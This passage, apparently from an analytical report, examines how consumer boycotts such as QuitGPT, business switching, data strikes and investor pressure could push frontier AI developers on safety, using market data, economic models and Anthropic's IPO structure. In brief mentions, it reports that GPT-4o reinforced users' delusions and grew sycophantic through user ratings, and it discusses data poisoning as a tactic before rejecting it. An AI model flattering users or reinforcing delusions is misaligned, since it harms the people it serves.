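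Anthropic's refusal strengthened this criticism by showing that a developer could turn down the Pentagon's terms, and its public explanation gave critics specific terms to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic also offered angry customers an alternative to OpenAI. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, complained that the other AI companies had not united behind Anthropic. Each of them could have refused separately, but an agreement to refuse together might have raised the antitrust problems that advertisers faced over X.

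QuitGPT's history is some evidence that the boycott was not the main cause of OpenAI's partial concession. The campaign already claimed 700,000 participants in February, but it had won nothing on donations. The concession came only after employees, lawyers and the press took up a different issue, the Pentagon contract. The comparison is imperfect because the boycott also grew much larger after the Pentagon deal, and an executive may guard his right to donate more closely than a contract clause.

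OpenAI also needed little persuading. Once the Pentagon was willing to add the language, the cost of conceding (C) was close to zero, so even a modest threat to profit (L) or reputation (R) would be enough to satisfy the inequality L + R > C. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The pressure would have faced a harder test if the Pentagon had refused and OpenAI had had to choose between its critics and a contract worth up to $200 million.

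The most likely explanation is that employees and legal critics determined what OpenAI changed, while the boycott made the issue more urgent. Several kinds of evidence could test this:

- Dated drafts of the amendment would show whether OpenAI began work on it before or after it saw the jump in cancellations.
- Messages among executives might mention subscribers, resignations or particular legal objections.
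- Cancellation records, with the reasons that customers gave, would show how much money was at risk by Monday, before any loss appeared in revenue.
- Records of complaints from business customers would show whether larger buyers had also threatened to leave.

Even QuitGPT's organisers credit both public and employee pressure. The two are hard to separate, because employees also read the headlines about uninstalls.

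### After the surge

ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high in March, but most of the surge had faded within two months. Sensor Tower found that uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier and 132 percent higher in April, according to *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* (Bonifield, 2026). But ChatGPT also had many more users than in 2025. Monthly users were up 78 percent in April, apparently on the same yearly comparison, so uninstalls per user were about 1.3 times (2.32 ÷ 1.78) the level of a year before. For March, the same calculation gives between two and three times, depending on how far user growth had slowed by then.

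ChatGPT's growth slowed in the spring, while Claude's downloads rose to eleven times their level of a year earlier. The boycott can explain only some of this. Before QuitGPT existed, OpenAI had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Futurism. CTV News attributes the delay in reaching it to stronger competition.

Subscription numbers are harder to interpret because OpenAI was changing its prices. It expected subscribers to its $20 Plus plan to drop by about 80 percent during 2026, to nine million, and hoped to attract 112 million to a new $8 plan. A sharp fall in Plus subscriptions would look like a successful boycott even if hardly anyone had left in protest.

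OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion on 29 September. OpenAI had 900 million in late February. The increase of 300 million is 120 times the 2.5 million participants that QuitGPT claimed in March. OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, but not by much. The organisers' highest claimed total is 4.5 million people, and even if all of them had left for good, they would equal less than half a percent of the September figure.

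The campaign spread to schools and universities. Its organisers told Psst.org that they had supporters at Harvard, Stanford and several other universities, and that high-school students in Minnesota were starting clubs. A student group at Berkeley planned a QuitGPT rave. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year, which is as much revenue as OpenAI gets from more than 4,000 people with $20 monthly subscriptions. As in the campaigns against Barclays and Fox News, organisations that buy in bulk may give campaigners more power than individual customers do.

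### Did any safety practice change?

The amendment restricted what one customer could do with OpenAI's models. It did not change how OpenAI tests a model for dangerous abilities, protects its weights from theft or decides whether to delay a release. It also gave no new protection to OpenAI's other customers.

The Pentagon agreement included technical safeguards. OpenAI runs and updates its own filters on the system, and its safety researchers have security clearances so they can help oversee the work. These measures could catch misuse that a contract clause would only forbid. But OpenAI announced them on 28 February as part of the deal that set off the surge, so they were not a response to it.

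OpenAI did make one change relevant to safety in the boycott's early weeks, when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. QuitGPT's website had listed the model among the worst for reinforcing delusions. But OpenAI announced the retirement on 29 January, when the campaign was still very small, and the lawsuits over users' deaths gave the company a much stronger reason to act than the boycott did.

OpenAI employees and outside analysts asked for independent lawyers to read the whole Pentagon contract and report to concerned staff. Such an outside review would have been closer to a change in safety practice, but OpenAI's announcement of the new terms did not include one.

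## Switching costs and concentration in the AI market

Switching costs are the money, time or quality a customer loses by moving to another supplier, and they limit how many customers a campaign can persuade to leave. Many of the people who joined QuitGPT could replace ChatGPT in minutes, but a company that has built its software around one model has much more to lose. Where customers go also matters, because the obvious alternatives to a frontier developer are mostly other frontier developers.

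### Who pays the developers

Frontier developers earn money in four main ways. Individuals pay monthly subscriptions. Businesses pay to call a model from their own software through an API, usually by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. Advertisers pay to reach people who use a free chatbot. Companies such as Google and Microsoft also bundle AI with cloud services or office software, which makes its share of the price hard to separate.

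AI companies differ in their sources of income. Taboga (2026) writes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that OpenAI has the most consumer subscribers and that businesses use Anthropic's models extensively. Google can pay for its models with income from search advertising and cloud computing, so a boycott of its chatbot alone would affect only a small part of its income.

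OpenAI's average subscriber is also becoming less valuable to the company. If OpenAI reached its 2026 targets of nine million people on the $20-a-month plan and 112 million on the $8 plan, they would pay about $12.9 billion a year, most of it from the cheaper plan. OpenAI loses $96 a year when someone cancels an $8 subscription, compared with $240 for a $20 one. A boycott among $8 subscribers would therefore need two and a half times as many cancellations as one among $20 subscribers to cut revenue by the same amount.

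Estimates of market share depend on what is counted. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that OpenAI's share of the market for model services fell from 65 percent in early 2023 to 34 percent in early 2026. The four largest companies together held 81 percent. The sum of the squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. A market split equally among five companies would score 2,000. Du calls this moderately concentrated, but under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

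In a late-2025 survey by Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), reported in *Beyond Benchmarks*, 67 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, 48 percent had used Google's Gemini and 25 percent had used Claude. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because some respondents used more than one assistant. Among businesses, a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

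### How easily individuals can leave

Multi-homing means using several competing suppliers at the same time. Of the 170 active users who gave Awan and colleagues complete answers, 82 percent had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and 53 percent had used at least three. People who already use several assistants can leave one company without learning a new product.

The sample is far from typical, however. The researchers recruited mainly on Reddit and through professional networks. About half the respondents were software developers or students, and four in five used AI daily. The survey also counts someone who tried a rival service once in six months as a user of it. The share of the general public that uses more than one AI service is probably lower.

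The survey also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent, or $5 a month on the $20 plan. A fifth said they would switch to a competitor, and another 14 percent said they would stop using AI altogether. The cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers claimed to have caused came to less than 0.4 percent of OpenAI's subscribers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people are more likely to say they will leave than to do it, but the gap suggests that a modest price rise could drive away more of OpenAI's customers than a well-publicised boycott did.

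Leaving an AI assistant gets harder as it learns more about its user. According to Taboga, the main obstacles include losing past conversations, losing the personalisation built on them, and having to set up agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) again. Tools that import one chatbot's memory into another, like the one Claude offered during the QuitGPT surge, remove part of the first obstacle. Replacing an agent takes more work, because someone who uses one for email, a calendar and online purchases has to reconnect each account, decide what the new agent may do in it, and cancel the old agent's access. If agents become common, joining a boycott will take more work than it did in early 2026.

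Some customers cannot stop paying for AI without giving up other software. If an employer buys an office suite whose price includes an AI assistant, the fee stays the same when an employee refuses to use the assistant, and the supplier even saves some computing. To withhold money, the employer would have to give up the suite's word processor, email and stored files as well. Individual boycotters have little effect on this revenue, and they may not know which developer's model the product uses.

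### How easily businesses can leave

Developers regularly shut down old models, and software that still calls one stops working. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) used these shutdowns to study what businesses and programmers do when they have to change models. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 3,933 switches away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had already retired.

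A model's retirement is a good time to switch providers, since developers have to edit their code anyway. But of the 2,236 code changes that named the new model, only 8 percent switched to a different provider, and another 16 percent added a second provider while keeping the first. Projects whose software had broken were no more likely to switch than the rest.

The size of the edit depended on how deeply the software relied on the model:

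| How the software uses the model | Share of projects | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it written instructions | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets it act through tools or as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Has it search a collection of documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Relies on a version trained further on the project's own data | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Most projects changed very little code, so the work of rewriting it cannot explain why so few left their provider. The table understates the effort of leaving, though, because most of these changes were between models from the same provider, and lines of code do not measure the time spent testing a new model. GitHub projects are also often small, and a bank that has to satisfy its regulator before changing suppliers would need much longer.

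Experience with a developer's models is another reason for customers to stay. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a company that builds on one developer's AI gradually learns where it fails and how to correct it. Unless that knowledge carries over to a rival's AI, each year of use makes switching harder, and the developer may charge a low price at first to encourage use. A campaign would then do best to target organisations that have not yet chosen a supplier. British activists took this approach when they focused on students who had not yet opened a bank account.

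Companies can avoid committing to one model by using a routing layer, software that sends each request to the model they select. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) expects such layers to lower switching costs over time. Routing layers were still rare in Kim's data, where only 3 percent of the changes were in projects that already had one.

Some customers also compete with their supplier. Anthropic, for example, sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and sells model access to companies that make rival coding tools. In Besanson's analysis, a developer in this position can profit from giving rivals slower service or withholding its best model, as long as it does not lose too much in fees. These customers therefore have good reason to buy from several developers, but a public boycott would be risky for any that still needed the boycotted developer's best model.

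Customers do switch models where switching is easiest. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets programmers use hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had reached about a third of use by late 2025. Some new models gained substantial traffic within weeks. OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z produced the study, and OpenRouter's users are presumably the customers who most want to switch.

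Taboga's later estimates from the same marketplace show how little a falling share can hurt:

| Week beginning | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four leading US labs (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, the four labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) lost almost two-thirds of their share of traffic, but their traffic nearly tripled. Their share of spending must be much higher than their 23 percent share of traffic. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, the four labs would collect about 70 percent of spending if all the other traffic went to open models. In a market growing this fast, a boycott may only slow a developer's growth,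 which managers will tolerate more easily than a fall in revenue.

### Where the money goes

Boycotts have long been thought to work better when customers can switch easily. Egorov and Harstad (2018) argue that they are more likely to be effective in highly competitive industries, where close substitutes make it easy for customers to join and thin profit margins make it costly for the company to resist. Their example is the 1995 boycott of Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform. German drivers could use the next petrol station, and Shell's sales there fell by 40 percent at one point before it gave up the plan. In concentrated industries, Egorov and Harstad expect boycotts to fail more often and regulators to settle the matter. The AI market has features of both kinds of industry, since a handful of companies sell products that many people can easily swap.

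If boycotters move to a rival, their money still pays for frontier AI. Suppose one developer spends 10 percent of its revenue on safety and a less careful one spends 2 percent. In a boycott of either developer, 100,000 people cancel subscriptions worth $240 a year each. Four-fifths of them move to the other developer, and the rest stop paying for AI.

| Change per year | Boycott of the less careful developer | Boycott of the more careful developer |
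|---|---|---|
| Target's revenue | −$24.0 million | −$24.0 million |
| Rival's revenue | +$19.2 million | +$19.2 million |
| The two developers' revenue combined | −$4.8 million | −$4.8 million |
| Their safety spending combined | +$1.4 million | −$2.0 million |

The target loses the same amount in both cases, and leakage may even hurt it more because a competitor gains. But the industry keeps 80 percent of the money, and boycotting the wrong company reduces spending on safety. Campaigners can easily make that mistake, since the best-known developer is the most attractive target but may not be the least careful.

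Innes (2006), in *A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition*, analysed this choice of target with a model of two competing firms, one larger than the other. An activist group wants both to adopt a cleaner but more expensive technology. In Innes's 2004 working paper of the same title, a customer buys from the large firm if

P₁ + θ − k + d < P₂

P₁ is the large firm's price and P₂ is the small firm's. The customer's preference for the small firm, θ, varies from person to person, and k is the large firm's general advantage. The extra reluctance that a boycott creates, d, grows with the money the group spends on the campaign.

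Suppose θ is spread evenly between −10 and 10, k is 2 and the prices are equal. Without a boycott, everyone with θ below 2 buys from the large firm, which gives it 60 percent of the market. A boycott with d = 4 moves the dividing line to −2 and cuts the large firm's share to 40 percent, unless the firm lowers its price.

The group gains more by changing the large firm because that firm produces more of the harm. It is therefore willing to fund a large boycott, and the large firm either concedes in advance or gives in quickly. The small firm expects only a small boycott and finds enduring it cheaper than changing, so the boycott may continue indefinitely. If the technology is expensive enough, neither firm adopts it. US boycotts between 1988 and 1995 partly fit this pattern, since those that ended within six months tended to involve an industry's dominant firm.

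By this reasoning, QuitGPT was right to choose OpenAI. But in Innes's model, leakage helps the boycotting group because every customer who leaves the small firm goes to a large one that has already adopted the cleaner technology. Boycotters who want a developer to delay dangerous models may find no rival that has agreed to delay its own. Innes also assumes that the group knows which technology each firm uses, but outsiders can check only some of a developer's safety practices.

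Rivals may benefit from the threat of boycotts. *The Competitive Effects of Consumer Boycotts* (Haan, 2023) models two firms, each of which loses when customers boycott it but gains more when they boycott its competitor. The threat can therefore raise both firms' expected profits. Claude gained in this way when its downloads surged after OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

Easy switching also makes some concessions more expensive. In the first section's hypothetical example, refusing the boycotters would cost the developer $25 million in profit and $50 million in damage to its reputation. Delaying its flagship model would cost $500 million, largely because customers would go to competitors. If switching became twice as easy, and this doubled the lost profit and the cost of the delay but left the damage to reputation unchanged, refusing would cost $100 million and the delay $1 billion. The campaign would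 then be further from winning the delay, but it would have a better chance of getting the company to publish its safety tests, which would still cost only $5 million.

### Which customers leave

A company can save money when a free user leaves. Suppose a free user costs $6 a year in computing and brings in $2 from advertising, while a $20 monthly subscription earns $120 a year in profit. If a million free users left, the company would save $4 million a year, enough to offset the loss of more than 33,000 paying customers. A boycott by a million people could therefore leave the company no worse off that year, even if one in 31 of them had been paying.

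These figures are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the result. If advertising brought in $10 per free user, each departure would cost the company $4. Free users may also subscribe later, and having many of them helps a company attract advertisers and investors. A campaign should still count paying and free users separately, because a combined total is a poor measure of lost profit.

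The people most willing to boycott a company may also have the least effect on its sales. In *Reasons for the (in)effectiveness of consumer boycotts* (2011), the economist Philippe Delacote points out that people with strong environmental views may already buy little of a polluting product, so the company loses few sales when they boycott it. People who worry about AI may likewise have used it little from the start.

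Delacote treats a boycott as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose something each month and the one that holds out longer wins. Suppose victory is worth $60 to each boycotter. A light user who loses $5 a month in convenience by using a second-best model can hold out for a year, while a programmer who loses $40 a month gives up after six weeks. The programmer probably also pays the developer far more, so the heaviest buyers have the most power over the company but also the most to lose by boycotting it. Multi-homing helps because a heavy user who already knows a good alternative loses less by relying on it.

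Customers are also tempted to leave a boycott to others. One person's cancellation hardly changes the outcome, and if the developer does change, everyone who wanted it to benefits, whether or not they took part.

### What business buyers reward

Businesses spend more per contract than individuals and can write safety requirements into their contracts, but their own interests give them only a partial incentive to demand safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies using a chatbot for customer service. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults a customer, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data.

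Better training makes the model more valuable to every agency, but the developer has to bargain with each of them over the fee and receives only part of that value. It therefore tends to invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. If agencies pay a flat fee and also do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that

developer's investment ÷ best investment for the industry = φ^(1 / (1 − ρ))

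Here φ is the developer's bargaining power and ρ is how well its general safety training carries over to the agencies' own tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are 0.5, the ratio is 0.5², so the developer does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit.

In this case the agencies make up the shortfall with their own training, because each wants a better chatbot than its competitors. Their products end up equally safe, though at a higher total cost. Adding rival developers to the model lowers the fees agencies pay but leaves the investment in safety unchanged. A buyer that can easily switch may therefore be able to bargain for a discount without getting any extra safety.

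Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and considers ordinary accidents whose costs fall on the buyers. Buyers have less incentive to pay for safety when the victims are strangers. Suppose a safeguard reduces a travel agency's chance of a $1 million accident by one percentage point. The agency should be willing to pay up to $10,000 for it. Another safeguard, which reduces the chance that somebody uses the same AI model to cause a $100 billion disaster by one in a million, is worth $100,000 to society. If the agency would bear a ten-thousandth of the damage, that safeguard is worth only $10 to the agency. The agency also can't make up for a missing safeguard with its own training, since that doesn't stop a thief from stealing the AI model's weights or a stranger from misusing it elsewhere.

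Individual users have similar priorities. When Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most about AI assistants, 22 percent of the 170 answers mentioned made-up facts and 15 percent, the next largest share, mentioned censorship, including refusals of harmless requests. Some users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had chosen it largely for its looser content policy. Developers therefore gain users when their products are reliable, but can lose them when safeguards refuse too much. A boycott over protection for third parties has to persuade buyers to consider more than their own experience of the product.

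### Open-weight and Chinese models

Boycotters have alternatives to the large American developers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent of OpenRouter's traffic over the year to November 2025 and approached 30 percent in some weeks. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a broad index of model ability. The index's tests cost 29 percent less to run on Kimi K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 worked at about half the speed.

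Businesses do switch when the savings are large enough. Lindy, an American start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier they can hold to a contract, and many worry that Chinese law can require companies to hand over data. Limited capacity also makes switching harder. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all, so a sudden mass departure from ChatGPT might overwhelm the smaller alternatives.

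A safety campaign can keep customers' money out of frontier development by steering them to open-weight models, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers pays the developer nothing. However, anyone can download the same model and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. In Tsoy's model, firms that use an open-weight model also generally end up with less safety training, because no developer adds more on behalf of all its customers. Before recommending an open-weight model, a campaign should decide whether it objects to a particular company or to the spread of dangerous abilities.

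### Withholding data

Customers also supply developers with data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes how the public could use this against technology companies. People can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), supply misleading data (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor. A chatbot user could join a data strike and still use the product by opting out of training on their conversations, where the settings allow it, and no longer rating answers.

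A strike needs many participants because each additional piece of data improves a model less than the one before. If a model's error rate is proportional to 1/n^0.3, where n is the amount of useful user data, losing a tenth of the data would raise the error rate by about 3 percent, for example from 10 percent to 10.3 percent. Under the same assumption, the error rate would rise by only about a tenth of one percent if all 4.5 million people whom QuitGPT claimed at its height each withdrew an average amount of data. Vincent and colleagues suggest recruiting people whose data is unusually valuable. For an AI developer, these might be expert programmers or doctors, though it could pay other experts to replace them.

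Deleting old data achieves little if the company keeps the model it trained on that data. Regulators can occasionally force a company to delete the model too. In 2021 the FTC made one company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Many people who leave a service never ask for their data to be deleted. In a study of the dating app Grindr that Vincent and colleagues cite, only a minority of those who deleted the app also tried to close their account or remove their data.

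Poisoning would be a poor choice for a campaign about safety. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed that even honest user ratings can make a model more sycophantic. Deliberately false ratings could make a model more harmful to everyone who uses it. Withholding ratings is less dangerous but could deprive the developer of reports that help it find unsafe answers.

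## Shareholders and lenders of AI developers

Frontier developers order chips and data centres years before customers pay to use them, so they need a great deal of investors' money. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, it would earn about $67 billion in a year, which is less than the payments due, and it also has to pay staff and other expenses.

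Investors who want safer AI could refuse to fund AI developers, or they could hold shares and vote. The effect of either choice would depend on who the other investors are and what rights their shares carry.

### Where the capital comes from

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that 980 million shares were sold at $83 each. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks managing the sale had exercised an option to buy 147 million more. Seven chip and cloud companies also bought shares privately at the same price.

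| Part of the sale | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public offering | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares sold through the banks | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to chip and cloud companies | $26.0 billion |
| Total | $119.5 billion |

About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold stock. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. Google and AMD had committed $12.5 billion of this under earlier agreements.

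Before its IPO, Anthropic relied on private funding rounds. In the last one, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026). Amazon and Google had together invested about $41 billion before the IPO. After it, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google owned 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

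Many of these investors are also Anthropic's suppliers. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of stock in the private sale, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, regardless of how much computing it uses. If Google withheld money over safety, it would be in dispute with a customer that had promised to spend about twelve times what Google had just invested. Campaigners can easily name these investors because there are only a handful, but each has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic growing.

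Google DeepMind can rely on Alphabet's advertising profits for funding, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised about $75 billion in its IPO in June.

OpenAI still raises its money privately. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. At the time, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of the new company, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's IPO filing would be public by the time Anthropic set its price. In early December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) still described an OpenAI listing as potential and reported that the company had lowered its target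 private valuation to $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's shares are not traded on an exchange, so a divestment campaign would have to persuade large private investors not to join the next funding round. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, pressure from staff and such investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still disagree about why he was dismissed, so this is not a clear case of investors overruling a safety decision, but it does show that they sided with the chief executive against the board.

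### Who can vote at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
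| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general vote decides three of the seven board seats and most shareholder questions, and the founders win it even if every other shareholder opposes them. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they will generally be unable to affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's.

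The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at their company for 90 days. Directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election at a time. KSL's Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once used this arrangement to resist takeovers, and that annual elections make boards more responsive to shareholders. So public investors would gain votes but still could not replace the board quickly.

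The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The current trustees are the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat is vacant. These four people matter more to a safety campaign than the millions who might own Class A shares, because they can replace most of the board.

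Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is skeptical about how they would use that power. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety, and he reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow its development of frontier models alone, because it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. If he is right, the structure protects Anthropic's managers from investors who want a delay as much as from those who want more profit.

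In its IPO filing, Anthropic treats reputation as a business risk, but much of the danger it describes comes from its safety positions. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan reports that it also says the Pentagon dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. In the inequality L + R > C, damage to a developer's reputation (R) can come from being too cautious as well as from being careless.

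Investors may also dislike a company that promises to put other things before profit. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's legal duty to the public could lead some investors to discount its stock. Anthropic was still valued at $1.5 trillion, so it could probably bear any such discount.

### How many investors would have to refuse

Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, which the section on fossil fuels explained, gives a rough estimate of what a divestment campaign would cost Anthropic. For a single volatile company it is:

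rise in the cost of capital ≈ P × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²) × S

The market risk premium, P, is again 6 percent a year. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so its fraction of the stock market, V, is 2 percent if all American shares are worth $75 trillion. Suppose that its shares are twice as volatile as the market, so that the ratio of the variances, S, is 4, and that their correlation with other shares, ρ, is 0.5. As before, γ is the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse to own the shares.

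With these numbers, the formula reduces to 36 basis points multiplied by γ / (1 − γ). A campaign could instead target six listed companies that develop or finance frontier AI: Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX and Anthropic. If they make up 20 percent of the market, have a correlation of 0.8 and have 1.5 times the market's variance, the multiplier rises from 36 to about 65 basis points.

| Wealth that refuses | Rise for Anthropic alone | Rise for all six |
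|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 basis points | 1.3 basis points |
| 10% | 4 basis points | 7 basis points |
| 20% | 9 basis points | 16 basis points |
| 50% | 36 basis points | 65 basis points |

Investors holding 58 percent of investor wealth would have to refuse Anthropic's shares to raise the cost of capital by half a percentage point, or 44 percent if they refused the shares of all six companies. If Anthropic's shares were three times as volatile as the market, the 58 percent threshold would fall to about 38 percent, which is still far more than any divestment campaign has achieved.

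Even a half-percentage-point increase in the return investors require would not hurt Anthropic much. Suppose they require 10 percent and expect the company's profits to grow by 6 percent a year indefinitely. A share's value is then proportional to 1 / (10 − 6). Raising the required return to 10.5 percent cuts that value by 11 percent, from $83 to about $74. To raise the same $117 billion, Anthropic would have had to issue about 176 million more shares, and existing owners would have given up roughly another 1 percent of the company.

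Anthropic's shares moved by more than that on their first day, falling 13 percent from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close. By the same calculation, a campaign that persuaded a tenth of all investors would lower the price by about 1 percent, and managers who had watched the first day's fall would struggle to notice a change that small.

Anthropic also has little need to sell more shares soon. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the IPO at $131 billion and says it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. That cash and the IPO proceeds would together cover more than three years of commitments at the current rate. The commitments will grow, but campaigners who wanted to use Anthropic's need for capital as leverage had their best opportunity before November.

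### Index funds

An index fund holds every company in a published list, usually in proportion to market value, so it cannot join a divestment campaign without changing its index. Its investors can move to another fund, but a fund that excluded all six companies would omit a fifth of the market.

This makes a boycott harder to organise, but it also makes those who do refuse more powerful. When a share becomes cheap, an ordinary investor may buy extra, while an index fund keeps to its fixed proportion. The investors who choose their own shares must therefore absorb everything the boycotters drop. If index funds hold a fraction i of all wealth, γ / (1 − γ) in the formula becomes:

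γ / (1 − i − γ)

If i is 30 percent and 10 percent of wealth refuses, the effect is 0.10 / 0.60 instead of 0.10 / 0.90, which is 50 percent larger. The share of all wealth that must refuse to raise Anthropic's cost of capital by half a percentage point falls from 58 to 41 percent. But only 70 percent of wealth is now free to refuse, so campaigners still have to persuade the investors who hold 58 percent of that wealth.

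Joining an index also brings in new buyers. Anthropic was not yet in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, when it listed. If index funds eventually hold a quarter of the shares sold through the banks, they will have to buy shares worth $23 billion at the offer price. A university with a $50 billion endowment, one of the largest in the world, would own about $1 billion of Anthropic shares if it held them in proportion to the market, so the index funds could buy all the shares sold by about 23 such universities.

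### Shareholder proposals about AI

Shareholders of the large listed companies have mostly asked for reports. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2024, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, requested a report on the risks of improperly using other people's data to train AI. The proposal won about 36 percent of the vote. Earlier that year, Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that often files such proposals, asked Meta to report annually on misinformation that people create or spread with generative AI, and on what the company was doing about it. That proposal won about 17 percent. At Amazon, a trade union proposal for a board committee on AI won roughly 10 percent.

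The Meta result understates investors' concern. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of Meta's votes, so a proposal he opposes fails even if every other shareholder supports it. If all shareholders voted and Zuckerberg opposed the proposal, the 17 percent of votes in favor came from holders of more than 40 percent of the votes he doesn't control. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, likewise control just over half of that company's votes. Of the four companies, outside investors could win only at Microsoft and Amazon, where each share has one vote.

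The largest investors sometimes support shareholder proposals. Before Microsoft's shareholder meeting in December 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned more than 1 percent of the company, said it would vote for a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. Microsoft opposed the proposal, and shareholders rejected it.

None of these proposals would have required a company to test a model or delay its release. Meeting their demands would have cost little, which by the inequality should make a concession more likely. McDonald's replaced its foam cups after a shareholder proposal about them failed, so a minority of 36 percent could be enough to move Microsoft on a small matter. But investors who voted to delay a flagship model would be voting against their own expected profits.

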